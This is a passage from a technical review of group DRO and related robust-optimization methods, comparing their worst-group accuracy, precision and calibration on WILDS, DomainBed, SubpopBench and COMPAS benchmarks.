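Both of these problems are less severe in Camelyon17. Its training set has about 302,000 patches from three hospitals, so group DRO can estimate each hospital's loss well. Group DRO scored slightly higher than standard training on held-out patches from those hospitals (93.7% vs. 93.2%) and at the validation hospital (85.5% vs. 84.9%), and slightly lower at the test hospital, but all three differences are well within the noise.

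The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides, and reweighting three kinds of stain doesn't teach a model about a fourth. Artificially varying the colors of the training images does add new variation. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which this closed the accuracy gap between hospitals on a similar dataset made from the same slides.

### Worst-subgroup scores on FMoW, PovertyMap and Amazon

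FMoW looks like a better fit for group DRO because it is scored by accuracy in the worst region, and all five regions occur in the training data. The training data has far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. On test images from 2016 onward, a standard model was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

The regional gap appears only in the later years. Koh and colleagues found none when they tested models on images from the same years as the training data, which end before 2013. If the groups are regions, little in training would therefore lead group DRO to favor Africa, because the model doesn't do badly there on images from those years.

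Using years as groups wouldn't solve this, because group DRO would then give more weight to whichever past year had the highest loss, regardless of region. Grouping by both region and year would let it upweight, say, Africa in 2009, but this helps only if African images from 2009 resemble those from 2016. Group DRO's guarantee covers mixtures of the training groups, and African images from later years are not such a mixture.

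Training on more recent images does help. When Koh and colleagues replaced part of the training set with images from the test years, standard training reached 48.6% accuracy in the worst region. Group DRO was trained without those images and could only reweight the older ones.

PovertyMap tests models on new countries and scores them by the lower of the correlations for urban and rural areas. As in FMoW, moving to new domains widens the performance gap between the subgroups, so the losses on the training countries understate the gap that group DRO would have to close.

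Another problem on PovertyMap is that models are trained to minimize squared error but scored by correlation. Suppose three villages have true wealth values of −1, 0 and 1. A model that predicts 1, 2 and 3 has a correlation of 1 but a mean squared error of 4. A model that predicts 0 for all three has an error of only 0.67, even though it doesn't distinguish between them. Standard training minimizes squared error too, but group DRO also uses it to weight the groups, giving more weight to those with higher error. A country with large differences in wealth may get a high weight simply because its errors tend to be larger.

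It is not certain that group DRO did worse than standard training on PovertyMap. The five splits test models on different countries, and some countries are probably harder than others for every method. The standard deviation of 0.06 would include that variation, so comparing the two methods split by split would be a more sensitive test than comparing their averages.

Group DRO made no measurable difference on Amazon, which is harder to explain than the FMoW result because the problem is visible during training. Accuracy varies about as much among reviewers in the training data as among new ones. One likely reason group DRO didn't help is that it focuses on the single reviewer with the highest loss, while the score depends on the reviewer at the 10th percentile of accuracy. Among thousands of reviewers, the worst one may be someone whose star ratings have little to do with what they write.

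### DomainBed and the objection that group DRO was designed for something else

Koh and colleagues say that they tried group DRO on new domains "for completeness", and that Sagawa and colleagues developed it for subpopulation shift. They say much the same of CORAL, which came from research on adapting models with unlabeled test data. This is a fair defense of group DRO, and it fits the method's higher score on CivilComments, where all the test groups also occur in training. The defense is less convincing for Amazon, where the aim was even performance across people and performance was already uneven in training.

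*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reported a similar result on DomainBed, under conditions more favorable to group DRO. It compared nine methods on DomainBed's seven image datasets, holding out one domain at a time, such as cartoons, and training on the others. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran a random search of 20 hyperparameter combinations for each method and repeated the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

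They also compared three ways to choose the final hyperparameters. The first uses held-out data from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and averages the accuracy on the one left out. The third uses data from the test domain, which is not possible in practice but shows how much a perfect choice might add. The table gives average test accuracy over all seven datasets and over the six other than DomainNet.

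| Hyperparameters chosen on | Standard training, all 7 | Group DRO, all 7 | Standard training, without DomainNet | Group DRO, without DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0 | 65.5 | 71.3 | 70.9 |
| Left-out training domains | 63.8 | 61.8 | 67.6 | 66.7 |
| Test domain | 68.9 | 68.4 | 73.6 | 74.1 |

Group DRO trails standard training by 0.5 to 2 points averaged over all seven datasets, mostly because of DomainNet. With hyperparameters chosen on the training domains, group DRO reached 33.7% on DomainNet and standard training reached 41.2%, with standard errors of 0.2 points. Averaged over the other six datasets, the two methods are within a point of each other.

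When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose models using data from the test domain, group DRO was about half a point ahead of standard training on those six datasets. Most of that lead comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of tinted digits in which color is a misleading clue. Group DRO scored 61.2% there and standard training 58.5%. So group DRO can produce somewhat better models in such a case, but the researchers didn't select those models when they used the two realistic rules.

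The DomainBed results suggest that group DRO's large losses in WILDS are not typical of domain generalization. Group DRO usually comes close to standard training, but doesn't beat it, when there are only a handful of domains and each method gets its own hyperparameter search. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that none of the other eight methods beat standard training's average accuracy by more than one point under any of the three model-selection rules. They suspected that their standard training did so well because they used a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning.

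### Later scores on WILDS

More recent figures for FMoW look similar to the original ones. Wizwand's *Satellite Image Classification on FMoW WILDS*, an online table of benchmark scores, lists 31.1% for group DRO and 31.3% for standard training in entries dated December 2024. This is weak evidence that the ranking has held, because papers often copy baseline scores from earlier work instead of rerunning the methods.

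The highest score in that table is 42.8%, for the last-layer retraining method DFR, more than 11 points above group DRO. That lead would be less impressive if the retraining data included images from the later years, because DFR would then have had the same kind of help that standard training got when it reached 48.6%.

On iWildCam, better pretrained networks have improved results more than any of the robust objectives in the original comparison. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)* lists standard training with ViT-L, a large vision transformer, at a macro F1 of 41.4 in an entry from December 2022. This is about 10 points higher than Koh and colleagues got with ResNet-50, and a different way of fine-tuning a ViT-L reached 46. Those gains come from changing the network and its pretraining, so they don't show whether group DRO would do better or worse than standard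 training on the same large model.

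## Image, text and medical datasets with underrepresented groups

Most WILDS datasets test models on new domains, which group DRO's guarantee does not cover. Group DRO is more likely to work when the test groups also occur in training but some of them are small. Sagawa and colleagues ran their 2019 experiments on three datasets of this kind, and Yang and colleagues included all three in SubpopBench in 2023.

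### The original experiments

Two of the three datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, consist of photos. The smallest group in CelebA is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos. The third dataset, MultiNLI, consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to tell whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nothing", so a model can do well by treating those words as a sign of contradiction. It then does badly on the smallest group, the 1,521 of 206,175 pairs in which the second sentence contains one of these words but follows from the first.

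Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the photos and BERT, a pretrained language model, on the sentence pairs. With the usual settings, they trained until the models fit the training data almost perfectly. They also tried strong regularization, either by raising the $L_2$ penalty to 1,000 times its usual size for CelebA and 10,000 times for Waterbirds, or by stopping training early. Early stopping meant one pass through the photos instead of 50 or 300, and three passes through the sentence pairs instead of 20. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

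| Dataset | Regularization | Standard training, train | Standard training, test | Group DRO, train | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Usual | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong $L_2$ penalty | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Usual | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong $L_2$ penalty | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
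| CelebA | Early stopping | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Usual | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With the usual settings, group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and less than a point on MultiNLI, because it acts only on the training loss. Once a network fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in every group, so giving blond men six times as much weight barely changes the weighted average. The group weights also stop changing, because the update multiplies each of them by $\exp(\eta L_g)$, which is 1 when $L_g$ is zero.

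The network still does badly on blond men in new photos because it can memorize the ones in the training set while relying on gender for everyone else. The group DRO objective does not include test accuracy, so it does not penalize the large gap between training and test accuracy in this group.

Sagawa and colleagues write that they found no improvement under the usual settings, but in their own results for Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group test accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%. This is consistent with the argument about zero loss. The losses are not yet zero early in training, so the group weights can influence which of the many networks that fit all the training photos it arrives at. Some of the difference could also be chance, since the results of standard training on Waterbirds vary a lot between runs.

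Under strong regularization, the network has to make some errors in training. Standard training makes them where they raise the average loss least. In Waterbirds, the 56 photos of waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the training set. Under a strong $L_2$ penalty, worst-group training accuracy fell to 35.7% with standard training but stayed at 97.5% with group DRO. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new photos.

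### Tuned standard training and fixed weights

Strong regularization made standard training much worse on small groups, so comparing it with group DRO under the same penalty exaggerates the benefit of group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tuned each method separately, choosing the penalty and stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy. They included upweighting, which here means sampling every group equally often during training. The figures in parentheses are standard errors due to the finite size of the test groups.

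| Dataset | Standard training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points over tuned standard training and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On the two photo datasets, upweighting achieved most of the gain, and group DRO's lead over it was 3.4 and 5.6 points, or 1.5 to 2 standard errors.

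On MultiNLI, however, upweighting did slightly worse than standard training. Sampling the six groups equally meant drawing examples from the smallest one almost 23 times as often as in standard training. Sagawa and colleagues think this gave the rare group too much weight and the others too little. Group DRO can avoid this by lowering a group's weight once its loss falls below that of the others.

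Part of group DRO's score on the photos comes from an addition that allows for overfitting. Under the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group still fell by 15.4 points between training and test photos, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's loss that depends on its number of training examples $n_g$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \left\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}.$$

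$C$ was chosen on validation data. With $C=2$, the best value for Waterbirds, the term added to each group's training loss is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Group DRO therefore treats the two groups as equally bad when the smaller group's training loss is 0.23 lower. Adding the term raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, where the groups overfit by more similar amounts.

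Group DRO can work even when the training groups don't exactly match the groups of interest. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which gave 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used gender and 37.8% for standard training under the same penalty. But lipstick closely tracks gender in celebrity photos, so a less closely related attribute might work less well.

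### SubpopBench's datasets and settings

The three original datasets all have a known attribute that misleads the model. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether robust methods also work when groups are small for other reasons. They trained over 10,000 models and sorted the 12 datasets by the four types of shift in their scheme. Here is an example of each:

- **Spurious correlation:** In CXRMultisite, 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy ones from another, so a model can learn to recognize the hospital.
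- **Attribute imbalance:** Only about 7% of the MultiNLI training pairs contain a negation word.
- **Class imbalance:** In CheXpert, about 90% of the X-rays belong to one of the two classes.
- **Attribute generalization:** For NICO++, the researchers removed every combination of attribute and class with fewer than 75 images from the training set, so a class may never appear in dim light until the test.

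Many of the datasets combine several types.

| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Types of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Spurious correlation, class imbalance |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor background | Spurious correlation |
| CXRMultisite | Pneumonia on a chest X-ray | Hospital | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance |
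| CheXpert | Any disease on a chest X-ray | Race and gender | Attribute and class imbalance |
| MIMICNotes | Death, predicted from clinical notes | Gender | Class imbalance |
| MIMIC-CXR | Any disease on a chest X-ray | Race and gender | Attribute imbalance |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | Attribute imbalance |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Demographic group mentioned | Attribute and class imbalance |
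| NICO++ | 60 classes of photo | Six settings, such as grass or water | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance, attribute generalization |
| ImageNetBG | 9 kinds of object | Background (no labels) | Attribute generalization |
| Living17 | 17 kinds of living thing | Subtype (no labels) | Attribute generalization |

The shifts also differ in strength. Yang and colleagues measure spurious correlation by the normalized mutual information between attribute and class, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. The value is 0.67 for Waterbirds, an artificial dataset, which is far higher than for any other dataset where they could calculate it. It is 0.11 for CelebA and 0.13 for MetaShift.

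The experiments tested the methods in three settings: with attribute labels for both training and validation data, for validation data only, and for neither. In the last two settings, group DRO treated each class as a group.

### Results without any attribute labels

The main results come from the setting without attribute labels. The next table gives the scores, sorted by how much group DRO gained over standard training. The standard errors in parentheses are calculated from the reported standard deviations over three runs.

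| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | Difference | Resampling | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 74.7 | +33.0 (2.0) | 74.3 | 75.8 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 68.3 | +10.7 (0.7) | 74.1 | 73.7 |
| CXRMultisite | 50.1 | 59.2 | +9.1 (0.5) | 55.0 | 60.8 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 73.1 | +4.0 (2.7) | 70.0 | 89.0 |
| Living17 | 27.7 | 31.1 | +3.4 (0.9) | 31.4 | 26.3 |
| MIMICNotes | 80.4 | 83.7 | +3.3 (0.1) | 82.6 | 80.2 |
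| MetaShift | 82.1 | 83.1 | +1.0 (0.6) | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 76.4 | −0.4 (0.5) | 77.7 | 74.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6 | 67.4 | −1.2 (0.3) | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 61.5 | −1.7 (1.2) | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.1 | −2.3 (1.4) | 66.8 | 63.8 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 31.1 | −3.9 (2.4) | 30.6 | 38.0 |
| Average | 59.9 | 64.5 | +4.6 | 64.3 | 66.2 |

Group DRO's average gain of 4.6 points across the twelve datasets depends heavily on CheXpert, where it gains 33.0 points. Its average gain on the other eleven is 2.0 points.

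The CheXpert gain comes from balancing the classes, which doesn't require DRO. Resampling the classes equally gives 74.3%, and weighting each class by the inverse of its size gives 73.7%. Standard training does badly because the rare class makes up only a tenth of the loss. Giving that class much more weight seems to fix most of the problem, whether the weight is fixed in advance or adjusted during training.

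Class balancing also helps on CelebA. Blond people appear in about 15% of the training photos, so giving the blond class more weight also gives blond men more weight. But it can't increase their weight relative to blond women, and without gender labels both group DRO and resampling stay well below the 88.9% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with those labels.

On MultiNLI the three classes are almost exactly the same size, so class weights do not correct for the rarity of negation words. The 2.3-point loss on MultiNLI and the loss on NICO++ are both within the noise. Three methods scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% on NICO++ in all three runs, which suggests that the worst group has very few test images. The 1.2-point loss on MIMIC-CXR is small but more than three standard errors.

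Some of the differences may reflect a lucky choice of hyperparameters, which the standard errors don't capture. In Living17, for example, the classes are all the same size, so resampling by class amounts to standard training, yet it scored 3.7 points higher. Group DRO's 3.4-point gain there is probably no more meaningful.

#### Scores that are not worst-group accuracy

The appendix to the SubpopBench paper shows another problem with the averages, which is that some of the summary scores are not worst-group accuracies. In the setting with attribute labels, the summary gives standard training 28.2% on Living17, but this is its average accuracy, and its worst-class accuracy is 8.7%. The summary gives 83.1% for MIMICNotes and 50.1% for CXRMultisite, while the detailed results give worst-group accuracies of 18.7% and 0.0%, respectively.

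The zero makes sense because about 98% of the CXRMultisite patients are healthy, and standard training produced a model with an average accuracy of 98.3% that found essentially none of the pneumonia cases. It is unclear what the 50.1% measures. In the setting without labels, the summary scores for these three datasets are similar, so they are probably not worst-group accuracy either.

Without these three datasets and CheXpert, group DRO's mean gain across the remaining eight is 0.8 points, and it would be negative if CelebA were also excluded. So the evidence that group DRO helps without attribute labels comes mainly from datasets where one class is rare, and resampling does about as well on those.

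#### Why retraining the last layer did better

DFR has the highest average in this setting, 1.7 points above group DRO, but most of that lead comes from Waterbirds. DFR retrains the last layer on validation data, and Sagawa and colleagues placed the birds in the Waterbirds validation set equally often on land and water. DFR therefore retrains on data without the spurious correlation even when it has no attribute labels. CRT, a similar method that retrains the last layer on class-balanced training data, reaches 76.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 89.0% for DFR.

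CRT still averages 66.1%, so retraining the last layer seems useful even without this advantage. To see why, Yang and colleagues balanced the training of the last layer and of the earlier layers, which extract features from the input, separately. Balancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with mainly spurious correlations and by 11.9 points on those with mainly class imbalance. Balancing the feature layers made little difference on either. Standard training apparently learned useful features on these datasets but combined them badly in the last layer.

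For attribute imbalance, by contrast, balancing the last layer had no effect, while balancing the features gained 1.1 points. Neither helped with attributes missing from training.

More pretraining data can also improve features. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on Waterbirds with standard training, its worst-group accuracy was 49.4% after pretraining on 1.2 million images, 69.9% after 14 million and 82.7% after 3.6 billion. On CheXpert, the same increase in pretraining data raised worst-group accuracy only from 40.4% to 52.5%, far below what class balancing achieved with a ResNet-50. More pretraining may therefore reduce the need for group DRO more when backgrounds are misleading than when classes are rare, but the comparison did not include group DRO on the larger models.

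### Results with attribute labels

Group DRO does much better when it can use the attributes. The table below gives worst-group accuracy from the detailed results for each dataset, which avoids the problem with the three summary scores. Reweighting here gives each group a fixed weight based on its size. ImageNetBG and Living17 have no attribute labels, so their groups are still classes.

| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | Reweighting |
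|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 78.6 | 86.9 |
| CelebA | 62.6 | 89.0 | 89.7 |
| MetaShift | 82.6 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| CXRMultisite | 0.0 | 19.3 | 19.4 |
| CheXpert | 50.2 | 74.5 | 75.7 |
| MIMICNotes | 18.7 | 72.6 | 60.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.9 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
| CivilComments | 63.7 | 70.6 | 72.5 |
| NICO++ | 37.6 | 37.8 | 41.9 |
| ImageNetBG | 81.0 | 78.2 | 81.0 |
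| Living17 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| Average | 50.8 | 63.9 | 63.5 |

The paper's own summary reports averages of 62.0 for standard training, 69.6 for group DRO and 70.8 for reweighting. If worst-group accuracy is used for every dataset, group DRO's gain over standard training grows from 7.6 to 13.1 points, and it slightly outperforms reweighting. The ranking of group DRO and reweighting is not reliable, because group DRO's score on CXRMultisite alone has a standard deviation of 13.7 points.

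These runs show each method at its best, because Yang and colleagues chose the models by worst-group accuracy on the test data. This helps every method, but it doesn't account for most of group DRO's improvement. On CelebA, group DRO scored 68.3% without attribute labels, 78.5% with labels for the validation data only, and 89.0% with labels for the training data too. Standard training scored 57.6%, 57.6% and 62.6% in the same three settings. On CheXpert, group DRO did no better with attribute labels (74.5%) than without (74.7%), which also suggests that class balance was what mattered there.

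Group DRO scored highest on MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, the two datasets where attribute imbalance is the only shift, and beat the next best method by at least 2.5 points on each. Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods do little for attribute imbalance. That holds when the attributes are unknown, but with attribute labels, group DRO gained 9.2 and 5.5 points over standard training on the two datasets. Fixed weights also failed on MultiNLI in the 2019 experiments, so two separate teams have some evidence that adjusting the weights during training is worthwhile on that dataset.

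Group DRO also beat fixed group weights on MIMICNotes, by 12 points. On the other nine datasets, fixed weights did about as well as group DRO or better, which is consistent with the title of Idrissi and colleagues' paper on simple data balancing.

SubpopBench closely matches the 2019 results for group DRO on CelebA (89.0% against 88.9%) and MultiNLI (76.0% against 77.7%), but its Waterbirds score is 78.6%, against 91.4% in 2019. The hyperparameter search may explain the Waterbirds gap. For image networks, Yang and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size but do not list the $L_2$ penalty as a setting they searched, and Sagawa and colleagues got 76.9% on Waterbirds with the usual penalty. However, reweighting reached 86.9% in the same search, so whatever lowered group DRO's score evidently affected reweighting less.

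### The cost in precision

Models with higher worst-group accuracy can produce many more false alarms. A class's precision is the share of a model's predictions of that class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest precision of any class. Yang and colleagues found that SubpopBench models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Group DRO has this pattern on three of the four datasets below in the results with attribute labels.

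| Dataset | Method | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-case precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Standard training | 62.6 | 76.4 | 98.4 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.0 | 61.5 | 98.1 |
| CheXpert | Standard training | 50.2 | 37.6 | 84.8 |
| CheXpert | Group DRO | 74.5 | 28.3 | 86.0 |
| MIMICNotes | Standard training | 18.7 | 63.1 | 85.3 |
| MIMICNotes | Group DRO | 72.6 | 25.7 | 85.0 |
| Waterbirds | Standard training | 69.1 | 60.7 | 91.0 |
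| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 78.6 | 70.9 | 95.5 |

The accuracies reported on CheXpert imply that, in a set of 1,000 X-rays with 100 from the rare class, standard training would find about 55 of the 100 and wrongly assign about 86 others to that class. Group DRO would find about 79 but wrongly assign about 190. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

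AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, hardly changed on MIMICNotes and rose by about a point on CheXpert. Group DRO therefore seems to have made the models predict the rare class more often without making them much better at recognizing it. Lowering the decision threshold of a standard model might achieve much of the same effect. CelebA is harder to judge because blond men are less than 1% of the data, so improving on them would barely change the overall AUROC.

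On Waterbirds, group DRO improved both precision and AUROC. The model became better at telling the birds apart, which is consistent with it relying less on the background.

Group DRO's predicted probabilities also became less reliable on the two medical datasets. The calibration error, which measures the gap between those probabilities and how often the predictions are right, rose from 8.6% to 21.1% on CheXpert and from 2.1% to 22.2% on MIMICNotes. Such an increase is expected when training treats a rare class as if it were common. A hospital would have to recalibrate the probabilities before using them directly, for instance to decide which patients to see first.

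### A 2026 study with scarce data

In their April 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender examined the same problem under harder conditions, using a different setup from the earlier experiments. They first trained image models on small datasets with very strong spurious correlations, then tried to correct the trained models. Researchers normally use group DRO from the start of training, but Delzer and Bender applied it at this second stage so that every method would start from the same biased model.

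This could put group DRO at a disadvantage. A biased model may already have memorized its few minority examples, which would bring their loss close to zero, as happened with CelebA under the usual settings in 2019. A poor result here would not show that group DRO fails in normal use.

Delzer and Bender compared group DRO and DFR with three methods based on explainable AI, which analyzes what a model's decisions depend on. The explanation-based methods generally did better. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters training images just enough to change the model's decision and adds the altered images to the training data. These images can give the model new examples of a rare combination, while group DRO can only put more weight on the few already in the training data.

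To test how much the methods depend on correct group labels, they also ran each method that needs such labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from an automated tool. The tool clusters images by the parts that influenced the model's decision. It performed poorly when the features were complex or the groups very uneven. Using lipstick in place of gender worked well in the 2019 experiment, but those researchers already knew what kind of attribute to look for.

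Choosing hyperparameters was also unreliable, because the validation sets had the same spurious correlations as the training sets and contained very few minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues had anticipated this problem and made the Waterbirds validation set more balanced than the training set. If its 1,199 photos had the same proportions as the training data, only about 14 would show a waterbird on land. One more correct prediction would then raise that group's accuracy by 7 percentage points, more than the difference between group DRO and upweighting on either of the 2019 photo datasets.

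## Robust objectives that use no group labels

CVaR DRO and chi-square DRO can be used without group labels because they give extra weight to individual examples with a high loss. If a model performs poorly on photos of blond men, those photos will usually have a high loss, so they should get extra weight.

For this to help, the neglected group must make up most of the high-loss examples. Blond men are 0.9% of the CelebA training photos. Even if all of them were in the worst tenth, they would be less than 9% of it, and the rest would be photos that are hard for other reasons, such as bad lighting or a wrong label. Waterbirds is a better case because 5% of its photos show a bird on the wrong background, and these could fill half of the worst tenth.

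### Results on SubpopBench

Yang and colleagues tested CVaR DRO and two other methods that identify hard examples. *Just Train Twice* (2021) proposes JTT, which trains a standard model, then trains a second model with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. LfF, from *Learning from Failure* (2020), trains two networks at the same time. The first network's loss function exaggerates its reliance on shortcuts, and the second network puts more weight on the examples that are hard for the first.

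The table gives the scores without any attribute labels, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Dataset | Standard training | CVaR DRO | Difference | JTT | LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 50.2 | +8.5 (2.2) | 60.4 | 13.7 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 75.5 | +6.4 (3.0) | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 60.2 | +2.6 (1.8) | 48.3 | 53.0 |
| MetaShift | 82.1 | 83.5 | +1.4 (0.5) | 82.6 | 72.3 |
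| CXRMultisite | 50.1 | 50.2 | +0.1 (0.7) | 57.9 | 50.1 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 62.9 | −0.3 (2.3) | 51.0 | 42.2 |
| Living17 | 27.7 | 27.3 | −0.4 (1.1) | 28.3 | 26.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6 | 68.0 | −0.6 (0.2) | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 74.8 | −2.0 (0.7) | 77.0 | 70.1 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 27.8 | −7.2 (2.7) | 30.6 | 28.8 |
| MIMICNotes | 80.4 | 65.6 | −14.8 (0.9) | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 48.2 | −18.2 (2.4) | 65.1 | 57.3 |
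| Average | 59.9 | 57.8 | −2.1 | 60.1 | 52.9 |

CVaR DRO has a lower average than standard training because of its results on MultiNLI and MIMICNotes. On the other ten datasets, it averages just under a point higher. The MIMICNotes score is probably not worst-group accuracy, so the 14.8-point drop there doesn't show that CVaR DRO did worse on the worst group.

On MultiNLI, the smallest group could make up at most 7% of the highest-loss tenth of examples. The rest probably includes many sentence pairs whose relation is unclear even to people, and giving those pairs extra weight does little to help with the rare pairs that contain negation words.

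The gain on Waterbirds is only about two standard errors. The CheXpert gain is more convincing, but resampling the classes gained almost four times as much. CVaR DRO also lost a lot of average accuracy on CheXpert. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 73.7% for CVaR DRO and 88.6% for standard training. Last-layer retraining with CRT beat CVaR DRO on both worst-group accuracy (74.6%) and average accuracy (79.3%).

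Class imbalance may also explain a large gain in a newer test on CivilComments. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports that CVaR DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 2.2% under standard training to 23.0%, while average accuracy fell from 89.1% to 83.5%. The standard model probably scored so low on its worst group because it classified almost all comments as non-toxic, and almost any extra weight on toxic comments would improve on that.

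JTT matches standard training on average only because it gains 18.7 points on CheXpert. On the other eleven datasets, it averages 1.5 points lower. LfF scored below standard training on nine of the twelve, and its results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points on CheXpert. Training its two networks together may partly explain this. *Just Train Twice* notes that alternating updates between two models tend to make training unstable, and JTT avoids them by finishing the first model before starting the second.

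### How mislabeled examples take up the weight

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples. Twenty are mislabeled and have a loss of 4, 100 belong to a minority group and have a loss of 1, and the other 880 have a loss of 0.2. With $\alpha=0.1$, CVaR DRO trains on the 100 examples with the highest loss, which are the 20 mislabeled examples and 80 from the minority. Their mean loss is (20 × 4 + 80 × 1) / 100 = 1.6, and half of that comes from the mislabeled examples, which are 2% of the data. The model can lower this objective by memorizing the wrong labels, which does not help the minority.

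A smaller $\alpha$ makes this worse. At $\alpha=0.02$, the model would train on nothing but the mislabeled examples.

The next table shows how each objective would divide its weight. The objectives in the last two rows first discard the 2% of examples with the highest loss.

| Objective | Mislabeled | Minority | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| CVaR DRO, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
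| Chi-square DRO, $\rho=0.5$ | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| CVaR DRO after discarding | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Chi-square DRO after discarding | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Under CVaR DRO, a mislabeled example can't get more weight than a minority example in the worst tenth, because both get the maximum weight. Chi-square DRO has no such maximum, so each mislabeled example gets about 3.5 times the weight of a minority example. The 20 wrong labels cut the minority's total weight roughly in half.

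### DORO

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of discarding into a training method. In each batch, it drops the fraction $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest losses and applies CVaR or chi-square DRO to the rest. Because it selects again for every batch, an example dropped once can still count later. In the example above, setting $\epsilon$ to 0.12 would discard the whole minority along with the wrong labels.

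The researchers first tested whether such outliers cause the problem, using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting which criminal defendants will reoffend within two years, with 5,049 training records. On the original data, both CVaR and chi-square DRO were less accurate than standard training, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then trained a standard model and removed the 200 records with the highest loss, and did this five times in all. *Contextures* (2025), which retells the experiment, reports that on the remaining 4,049 records the two robust methods became stable and did better than standard training.

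Removing a fifth of the data this way also removes correctly labeled records that are hard to predict, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels. In a second test, which isolates it better, flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data barely affected standard training but made both robust methods inaccurate and unstable again.

Zhai and colleagues then compared DORO with the other methods on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 95% confidence intervals. The groups differ from those in SubpopBench, with 4 overlapping groups on COMPAS and 16 on each of the other two datasets.

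| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CVaR DRO | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |
| Chi-square DORO | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 67.2 ± 2.5 |

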